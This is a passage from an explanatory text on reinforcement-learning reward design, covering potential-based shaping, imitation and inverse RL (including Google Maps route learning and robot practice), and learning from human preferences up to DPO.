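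When the agent first tries an action, the action's Q-value rises if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value, and falls if the reward is below that threshold. Müller and Kudenko therefore ask that the shaped reward exceed the threshold for steps to a higher potential and for the step into the goal, and fall below it for all other steps. The corridor with Φ(s) = s fails this requirement when the Q-values start at zero. Entering the goal earns −2, the lowest reward in the task, so after its first success the agent will tend to turn back from cell 3. The theorem guarantees that it will eventually stop doing so. If the designer divides the potential by 4, entering the goal earns +0.25 and the problem disappears.

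Scaling isn't always enough. If the goal is 20 moves away and Φ(s) = s/20, a step right from cell s earns (0.9 − 0.1s)/20. This is negative from cell 10 onwards, so the agent loses reward for approaching the goal through the second half of the corridor. Subtracting 1 from the potential of every cell except the goal adds 0.1 to the reward for each step that doesn't reach the goal. Steps right in the second half then earn a positive reward, but so do steps left from cells 1 to 10. One remedy is a potential that grows exponentially. If each cell's potential is more than 1/γ times that of the cell before (about 1.11 times here), every step right earns a positive reward and every step left a negative one.

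Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones can affect how quickly an agent learns, even though it changes neither the designer's ranking of those states nor the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko use the constant to cancel the gap between the ordinary step reward and the learner's initial Q-values. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they tried three initial Q-values and several constants. For each initial value, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

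They then tested constants with DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 per step. Constants that lowered the step reward or left it unchanged made learning faster and more reliable, while those that raised it kept performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, and the agent earns -1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, only two of the constants led to policies that solved the task reliably, and the better one exactly cancelled the step penalty. These are two small benchmarks with ten training runs per setting, but the effect is large for a constant that doesn't change which policy is best.

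The correction can backfire at the end of an episode. To cancel a step cost of 1 at a discount of 0.95, the designer has to lower the potential by 20 in every state except final states, where it must stay at zero. This adds 20 to the reward for the last step of any episode, including one that times out. In some runs on the grid with a step cost, the agent learned to hover around the cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and it never reached the goal within the training budget. Other runs with the same settings converged very quickly.

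### Algorithms that get no head start

Policy-gradient methods, like those that train language models on success tests, adjust the policy directly and don't need to store Q-values. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping has no effect on their average update. From any step onwards, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the current state, which is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so they give it no reason to prefer one.

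Shaping can still change the noise in the updates. The size of an update depends on the return minus the potential, so a moderate potential can make updates smaller and steadier, while a very large one makes them larger. In a one-step task, the noise increases if the potential is more than twice every available reward. With GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, even this effect disappears if the shaping rewards are part of each answer's total, because all the answers in a group start from the same problem and subtracting the group's mean removes the potential.

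Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments in which potential-based shaping did badly. They wrote bonuses for Cart Pole and Mountain Car and added them to the reward either directly or in potential-based form. The Cart Pole score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In Mountain Car, a score near 1 means the car gets out of the valley efficiently.

| Bonus | Added directly | Potential-based form |
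|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: for copying a good policy | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Cart Pole: for copying a bad policy | 9.0 | 500 |
| Mountain Car: for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car: for high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 |

In Cart Pole, the agent failed when given good advice and got a perfect score when given bad advice. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor results to bonuses that depend on the agent's action, which the 1999 theorem doesn't cover. They used the natural extension, F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. When the discounted bonuses are summed over an episode, the terms still cancel in pairs, but they leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. The agent therefore loses reward for taking the action that the designer recommended. With bad advice, the same penalty steers it away from the bad actions.

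The speed bonus needs a different explanation, since it rewards the car's motion and not a particular action. A likely one is that shaping gave these policy-gradient methods no guidance and they never found the way out. Müller and Kudenko used nearly the same potential on the same task and succeeded with DQN, which shaping does guide from the start. The two studies differed in their task rewards and other settings, so the choice of algorithm may not fully explain the different results.

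Gupta and colleagues propose a method that learns how much weight to give a bonus. An inner loop trains the policy on a mixture of the task reward and the bonus, while an outer loop adjusts the mixture so that the resulting policy does well on the task reward alone. The method coped with both good and bad bonuses, scoring 487 and 476 in Cart Pole and 0.99 and 0.90 in Mountain Car. In a grid with a misleading bonus for entering the centre, it learned to penalise the agent for going there. The method requires a second optimisation on top of the training itself, and the outer loop still needs the agent to earn the task reward sometimes.

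### The attempt to make any advice safe

*Reinforcement Learning* describes action-dependent potentials as valid and more expressive than ordinary ones. They are valid if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before comparing actions, which removes the penalty on recommended actions.

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues went further and claimed that a designer could add any bonus without changing the optimal policy. During training, their method learns an action-dependent potential whose discounted differences come to equal the designer's bonus. The agent thus seems to receive arbitrary advice while the guarantee still holds.

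Paniz Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that the claim was wrong. In the corridor, if the learned potential reproduces the bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right, the agent faces the same rewards as before, and going back and forth forever is again worth more than reaching the goal. Behboudian and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and let the advice directly influence the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

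### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

A designer who has no good potential can derive one from the agent's value estimates. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets each state's potential to the agent's current estimate of that state's value, multiplied by a constant η. As the estimates approach V*, the potential approaches ηV*. The method requires changing only one line of code.

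On 40 Atari games, the method raised DQN's median score from 45% to 60% on a scale where 100% is human performance. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the results.

The paper proves that the method converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At the discount of 0.99 used for the Atari games, the upper limit is about 0.005. The best results came at an η of about 2, about 400 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover them. It isn't entirely clear why such a large η worked. For a simpler learning rule, the paper proves that this kind of shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same factor, so part of the gain may come from faster updates.

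A potential of this kind can't help an agent find its first reward. If the estimates start at zero and the agent has never succeeded, the potential is zero everywhere and so is the shaping reward. In a corridor with the goal 50 moves away, the agent would still have to reach it by chance. A designer who knows the goal's direction can guide the agent from the start by setting Φ(s) = s/50. With a discount of 0.99, every step right, including the one into the goal, then earns a small shaping reward. Every step left is penalized, except at the wall, where the shaping reward is zero.

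Changing potentials also complicate the guarantee. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical theory covers fixed potentials, whereas in current systems both the learner and its guidance change during training. Many deep learning agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the stored rewards include old potentials, those potentials no longer cancel against the ones in newer rewards. The program can avoid this by storing only the task reward and recomputing the shaping reward at each update.

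### Dense rewards tuned by hand

Most dense rewards used in practice don't have the potential-based form. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts find them by trial and error. Nothing guarantees that the policy that maximises such a reward is also best for the task.

In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues observed experts designing rewards under conditions meant to resemble their normal work. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state and assigned rewards accordingly. These rewards specified the wrong task, because a learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards and not each one separately. The corridor bonus is a mistake of this kind. A step right is better than a step left, and rewards of 0.5 and 0 reflect that, but looping earns a larger total.

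The study also found overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the learning algorithm used to test it and works less well with others. The results on constants suggest one way this can happen. A designer who tries several rewards with one algorithm will keep those that match that algorithm's initial estimates and way of exploring. Another algorithm, or the same one with different settings, may start from different estimates and need a different reward. Others therefore need to check a published reward function before reusing it.

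Published rewards also often have more basic faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Driving rewards are hard to design because they must weigh competing requirements such as safety and speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) warns that naive rewards for walking robots can conflict with the desired behaviour and lead to erratic performance unless carefully tuned.

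A designer who tunes by hand can reduce these risks. The most important precaution is to compare policies by the task reward alone, since a rising shaped return may only mean that the agent has found a loop. Training again with a second algorithm shows whether the reward works only with the first. If a bonus depends only on the state, the designer can also turn it into a potential, which adds one subtraction per step.

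Potential-based shaping is most useful when the success test is sound, the agent learns values, and someone can score unfinished attempts. It suits navigation because the distance along the shortest route is a good potential and a program can often compute it. A half-written proof is much harder to score. When nobody can write the potential by hand, Müller and Kudenko cite work that derives it from demonstrations or from a formal description of the task's stages. Shaping doesn't help a designer who can recognise good driving but can't write a test for it.

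## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

A good driver who can't write a test for good driving can still demonstrate it. A demonstration is a trajectory from a person or another expert, with the state and action at each step but no rewards. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions without constructing a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the actions, then trains a policy on it. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

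### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. The network learns to predict the action a that the demonstrator took in each demonstrated state s. Training usually minimises the log loss, which is the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the demonstrated steps. Because the agent doesn't learn by trial and error, training is stable and requires no exploration.

The weakness is that the data cover only the states the demonstrator reached. A car that copies a good driver may drift slightly towards the kerb, where the good driver never was. It has no examples of how to steer back, so it is likely to make a further mistake. The classical analysis, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010, limits the damage as follows:

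expected loss ≤ ε · H · R

Here ε is the share of steps on which the copy disagrees with the demonstrator in the demonstrator's own states, H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible total reward. The chance of any mistake during a run is at most εH, and a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most R. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the bound is εH², which grows with the square of the task's length.

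Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, and it makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps. It loses about 5 of the 100 points available in a 100-step task, but about 368 of the 1,000 available in a 1,000-step task. In the corridor, a mistake would do little damage because a wrong step adds only two extra moves. The algorithm DAgger takes advantage of mistakes that are easy to recover from. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Its bound replaces R with the largest loss a single wrong action can cause, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

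Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying with the log loss can avoid the quadratic growth without an expert available to answer queries. For example, a learner might choose among a million candidate policies, one of which belongs to a demonstrator who never acts at random. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 1.7% of runs has less than a 1 in 25 million chance of agreeing with all of 1,000 demonstrations, so the chance that any such candidate agrees with them all is below 4%. The argument counts whole runs, so the length of each run doesn't matter. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidates, the loss is at most about R · log|Π| / n. This bound doesn't grow with H if the total reward is fixed, and grows only in proportion to H if every step can earn a reward.

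The result requires that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy and that the learner use the same policy at every step. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the copy's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

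The argument also assumes that a candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, which doesn't happen when an action is a real number such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out on their own. An error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps and about 13,800 times as large after 100.

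This is a worst case, and it did not occur with the walking robot, which also has continuous actions. The proof covers smooth policies that add no noise, or the same noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two techniques already popular in robotics do better on their hard example: diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complex random process, and action chunking, which commits the robot to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends chunking and more varied data.

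### Finding the reward behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning has to allow for demonstrators who don't always act optimally. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that a demonstrator follows trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the return and Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Good trajectories are the most likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrations on chosen features, such as distance travelled, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the data.

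Suppose that ten people walk from cell 2 of the corridor to cell 4. Nine go straight there in two steps and one turns back once and takes four, for an average of 2.2. The learner assumes that each step has a cost c and has to find c, with no discounting. It proceeds as follows:

1. It guesses a cost, say c = 1. A straight walk then has a return of −2 and a four-step walk −4, so each particular four-step walk is e⁻², or 0.14, times as likely as the straight one.
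2. It works backwards from the goal to give each cell a value, V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)), where the sum is over the available actions. The policy follows from π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). At c = 1 it moves right from cell 2 with probability 83%.
3. It works forwards to find how this policy behaves on average. From cell 2 it takes 3.06 steps.
4. It compares this figure with the demonstrations. The model takes 0.86 steps too many, so the cost must rise, and the learner returns to step 2 with a higher c.

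The process settles at a penalty of about 1.57, where the model also averages 2.2 steps and gives the straight walk a probability of 91%. With many features, the learner uses the same comparison to adjust each feature's weight. If a neural network computes the reward, the learner uses the comparison to adjust the reward of each step.

Steps 2 and 3 solve the whole control problem again for every guess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that the classic method also needs a list of all states and the probability of every transition. The method can also break down numerically. In the corridor, Z is infinite if the step cost falls below about 0.63, because there are so many long walks.

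### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial methods avoid fully training a policy for each candidate reward by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy. Guided cost learning, an early step toward these methods, keeps the maximum-entropy model but runs only a few rounds of policy training after each change to the reward. It samples trajectories from the partly trained policy and reweights them to correct for the difference between that policy and an optimal one.

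Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses a second network called a discriminator. The policy acts for a while, and the discriminator learns to output a number D near 1 for the demonstrator's state-action pairs and near 0 for the policy's. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with log D as its reward, and the cycle repeats. GAIL requires only demonstrations and the chance to act in the environment, not a model of how the environment works. Roy proposes a variant that also removes the reinforcement learning step.

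The best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the policy take action a in state s. If the demonstrator does something four times as often as the policy, D is 0.8 and the policy learns to do it more. Once the two behave alike, D is 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then the same for every action and would be useless for training another agent. GAIL produces a policy, and its reward is only a means to that end.

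### Different rewards that fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations can also fit more than one reward, which is a problem for a designer who wants to reuse the reward. Suppose every demonstration in the corridor goes straight to the right and ends at cell 4. A reward of 1 for reaching cell 4 explains this, and so does a reward of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. (The penalty rules out the endless loop that the shaping bonus allowed.) With either reward, going right is the best policy from every cell, so the designer can't tell the two apart from further walks to the right.

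The two rewards lead to different behavior if the goal moves to cell 0 and a wall closes the right-hand end. A designer who has the first reward changes the 4 to a 0, and the agent learns to walk left. The second reward has no goal to change, so an agent trained on it walks right until it reaches the wall and keeps pushing, because each attempt earns another 1. Watching one person walk to the new goal would have been enough to tell the two rewards apart, so varied demonstrations can be more useful than numerous ones.

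Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action. If the demonstrator steps right nine times in ten and left otherwise, this reward is −0.11 for a step right and −2.3 for a step left. It fits the data perfectly under the maximum-entropy model, but it only restates the policy as a reward, so it fails as a copied policy would when the goal moves. Even between these extremes, behaviour in one environment can't distinguish a reward from the same reward with potential-based shaping added.

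Justin Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to recover a reward that can be reused. Their discriminator contains two learned functions, combined as

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping and are meant to absorb whatever depends on the training environment, which leaves the reward in g. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant was trained and then two of its legs were disabled. The ant failed completely with GAIL but learned to crawl with the reward from AIRL.

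AIRL's guarantee holds if actions have predictable results and the true reward depends only on the state. Restricting g to states rules out rewards for particular actions, such as stepping right. Even when both conditions hold, the method recovers the reward only up to an added constant, which is harmless only if the agent can't influence when an episode ends. In the corridor, adding 1 to every step's reward would make wandering forever worth 10 and going straight from cell 2 to the goal worth only 2.8.

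### When a reward is worth more than a copy

Copying the demonstrations is much simpler than inferring a reward, so it is the better choice if the task, the surroundings and the agent's body will stay the same and the demonstrations cover the situations that matter. Inferring a reward doesn't by itself prevent compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues' result on exponential error growth also applies to inverse reinforcement learning done without interacting with the environment.

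Inferring a reward is worth the effort when conditions will change, because an agent can use the reward to learn new behaviour. It also helps when a designer could write a plausible reward but would miss what people care about. Rawat and Rust cite racing agents, trained with a hand-written reward for lap time, that matched human speed but controlled the car quite differently from human drivers. That difference could matter to a passenger, even though it may not matter in a race.

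Route planning is a good example because every request has a new destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats each road segment as a state and each permitted turn as an action, which gives 200 million states. With up to ten turns per segment, a reward table has at most 2 billion entries. A policy table needs a separate set of entries for each destination, up to 400 quadrillion in total. The system can also compute and store every segment's reward in advance, then answer each request with a fast search for the best path, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

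### Route preferences in Google Maps

The demonstrations were trips that people had made over two weeks with navigation switched on. The team removed identifying details and discarded trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length, leaving 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The model's inputs included each road segment's predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The team compared the model with two hand-designed rules, one that chose the fastest route and another that added hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

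Running the maximum-entropy method on the whole road network would have been too slow, so Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, trained a separate model for each and merged road segments that offered no choice. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, also makes a simpler assumption about drivers. It uses the full random policy for the first few steps away from the demonstrated route, then assumes that the driver takes the best path to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search can compute quickly. With ten random steps, the algorithm produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. They suggest that this may be closer to how people plan, weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest.

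The final worldwide model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 years of processor time to train. The main measure was how often the recommended route matched the driver's route exactly:

| Method | Worldwide, cars | Nine test cities, cars | Nine test cities, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
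| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report an improvement over the hand-tuned rule of 15.9% for cars worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers. Very little of it came from the new algorithm, which was only 0.4% and 0.2% more accurate than the next-best form of inverse reinforcement learning. The amount of data mattered much more. In the test cities, a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5% of car trips. Giving each road segment its own adjustable reward raised this to 49.3%, but fitting so many parameters requires a huge collection of trips.

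Some of those parameters correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a popular road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The hand-tuned rule penalized the road and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned reward cancelled that penalty, a correction no designer would have thought to write by hand.

An exact match shows that the model predicts the routes drivers take, which may not be the routes they would like best. Some drivers were presumably following the app's earlier suggestions. Even so, the result is strong evidence that inverse reinforcement learning works at scale when demonstrations are abundant, a map describes the environment and the goal keeps changing, though few applications meet all three conditions.

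### Robots that start from demonstrations and then practise

Roboticists use demonstrations heavily, but mostly to train an initial policy rather than to infer a reward. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's robots improve through practice.

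The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the specific task. Next the robot attempts the task itself, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty for failure, so the demonstrations play no part in defining it.

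A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, which turns the single label at the end of an attempt into feedback on every action. An action counts as good if it brings success closer than predicted, and every human correction also counts as good. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with a text marker for each kind, and when deployed it is given the marker for good actions.

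Practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made and varied garments it folded per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model trained only on demonstrations of the task. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and faced up, and each attempt started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It needed far fewer attempts than the millions DeepSeek's first model needed because the policy could already do most of the task.

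A robot can also practice in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each action. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model in reinforcement learning. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses one to generate extra experience between rounds of training.

| System | Task on a real robot | Demonstrations per task | Success before practice | Success after |
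|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Average of four tasks | 40–200 | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* | Packing a box | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* | Placing bread | 300 | 76% | 96% |
| *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* | Collecting pens | 500 | 72% | 88% |

The last three rows come from 25 trials each, so the improvement for bread is five more successes. But the direction of the effect is the same in every study. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports that learning from failed attempts as well as good ones beat DAgger on all four of its two-armed tasks. Rawat and Rust cite a self-driving system that combined copying with reinforcement learning and had 38% fewer safety failures than copying alone. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle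 Vedder expects the whole field to settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

Separate practice on each task may become less necessary. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single general model matches specialists that had each practised one task. The model also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. In ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*, the company behind the model is quoted comparing the results to those of human operators with hundreds of hours of experience.

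### Where demonstrations fall short

Google had its demonstrations already, but robot makers have to produce theirs, usually by having a person steer the robot. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, calls such data scarce and expensive. Dong (董), in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026), reports Yao's estimate that robots able to do everyday tasks on request, straight out of the box, may need about 100 million hours of it. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 50,000 years of work for one person. The estimate is a rough guess about a very ambitious goal, and a single task needs far less data.

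Videos of people are much cheaper, but they contain no motor commands, and a person's body differs from a robot's. A two-fingered gripper, for example, can't repeat what a hand does. *KnowDemo* (2026) works around this by turning human videos into simulated robot demonstrations. Policies trained only on these succeeded in 50–70% of real trials at tasks such as pushing a door shut and putting fruit in place. Physical Intelligence has studied how the ability to learn from human videos emerges as robot models grow. A reward based on results, such as whether the door is shut, avoids the mismatch between bodies because it applies to any body.

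The policies in *KnowDemo* failed when something hid the target object or when the microwave or drawers were far from their positions in the demonstrations. Inferring a reward doesn't remove this dependence on what the demonstrations cover. If nobody demonstrates what to do near a cliff edge, the data don't show how bad it is to fall off, and the reward the network assigns there is a guess. Yu and colleagues warn that agents trained to imitate may behave irrationally where human examples are missing or poor.

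Occasional slips by a demonstrator do little harm, since the maximum-entropy model assigns some probability to suboptimal actions. Consistent mistakes are worse because they look like preferences. If every driver avoids a good road out of ignorance, the inferred reward will penalise that road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their efforts to clean the data, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

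A demonstrator may also still be learning the task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best action by predicting that it is the person's latest choice. The observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most a fixed amount.

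However, they prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward from such a learner. Someone who has settled on thrillers behaves the same way whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable. The reward is easier to recover if the person keeps choosing every option with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward) and the estimates approach the truth. For example, if β is 1 and the person ends up choosing thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%, the difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.4. What the observer can learn therefore depends on an assumption about how people learn, which the choices alone may not confirm.

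Demonstrations are least useful when nobody has seen the best result, as in drug design. An agent can pursue the demonstrator's aims more effectively than the demonstrator did, so an inferred reward could in principle lead it beyond the known molecules. But it would then be searching among molecules unlike any in the data, where the inferred reward is least reliable. Roy instead gives a program several measurable properties to aim for and lets it search for molecules that combine them in different ways.

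## Rewards learned from comparisons

Many people can tell a good backflip from a bad one but couldn't write a test for it or steer a robot through it. Preference-based learning suits such tasks because people only have to judge. The agent makes attempts, a person says which of two is better, and a program fits a reward function to the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented the version that most later work follows.

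### From two clips to a reward

Their method runs four processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a program cuts its trajectories into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred clips a higher total reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output.

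As the policy improves, the person sees newer behaviour and the reward model learns from it.

The third process needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Here R(A) is the return of clip A, the sum of its rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the same rule to all possible trajectories instead of just two. The probability of preferring one clip depends only on the difference between the two returns. The person prefers the clip with the higher return 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way.

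Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P over the choices people made. Under the plain formula, one careless answer can have a large effect, since choosing the worse clip when the gap is 10 adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

An answer that picks one of two clips carries at most one bit of information. Nine answers can distinguish at most 512 candidate rewards, so picking out one of 1,000 takes at least ten comparisons. Ten would be enough only if every answer were correct and each pair split the remaining candidates in half. If every pair had a gap of 1, 27% of the answers would favour the worse clip. Each answer would then carry at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum would rise to more than 60 comparisons.

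The choice of pairs therefore matters. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models on different random samples of the person's answers. The program draws ten times as many pairs as the person will see, then shows the person those on which the models disagree most. Disagreement is only a rough guide to which pairs are worth asking about, and selecting pairs this way made performance worse on some tasks. One possible reason is that the models can disagree about two equally good clips, in which case the person's answer is nearly random.

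### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that had a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to score the result. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. For some runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Result against training on the true reward |
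|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700, by people | Nearly as good |
| The same eight tasks | 1,400, by the program | Slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong (Atari) | 3,300, by the program | As good or close |
| Space Invaders and Breakout (Atari) | Up to 5,500, by the program | Worse, though the agent improved substantially |
| Enduro (Atari) | 5,500, by people | Better |
| Qbert (Atari) | 5,500, by people | Failed to beat the first level |

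A learned reward can guide an agent better than the true reward. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true reward. The contractors who compared clips favoured any progress towards overtaking, which worked like reward shaping. In Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

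The team then taught agents behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and they probably understood what the method required better than a contractor would.

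People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For an Atari game, five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and computing cost about $25, so further savings on labour would not have reduced the total much.

The timing of the comparisons mattered. When the team collected them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the game.

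### How language models learn from comparisons

In a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer counts as one action. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still describes the classical process in three phases. The developer trains the model on good example answers, fits a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

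average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalizes the new model π for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model at the end of the first phase. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers, measured in nats. The penalty keeps these answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

By 2026, comparisons cover the qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness in the case of DeepSeek-R1.

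Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to the problem above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers y to the prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

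r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. A developer can therefore treat the language model as its own reward model and train it directly on the comparisons. The loss for each pair is −log P, as before, with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward.

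Suppose β is 0.1 and people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. Training then has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the preferred answer has 200 words, making each word about 5% more likely is enough to do this.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler code and more stable training. But the basic version learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't write new ones during training, so nobody judges the resulting behaviour unless the developer collects more comparisons and trains again. The Pong agent had problems under similar conditions.

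### Over-optimisation

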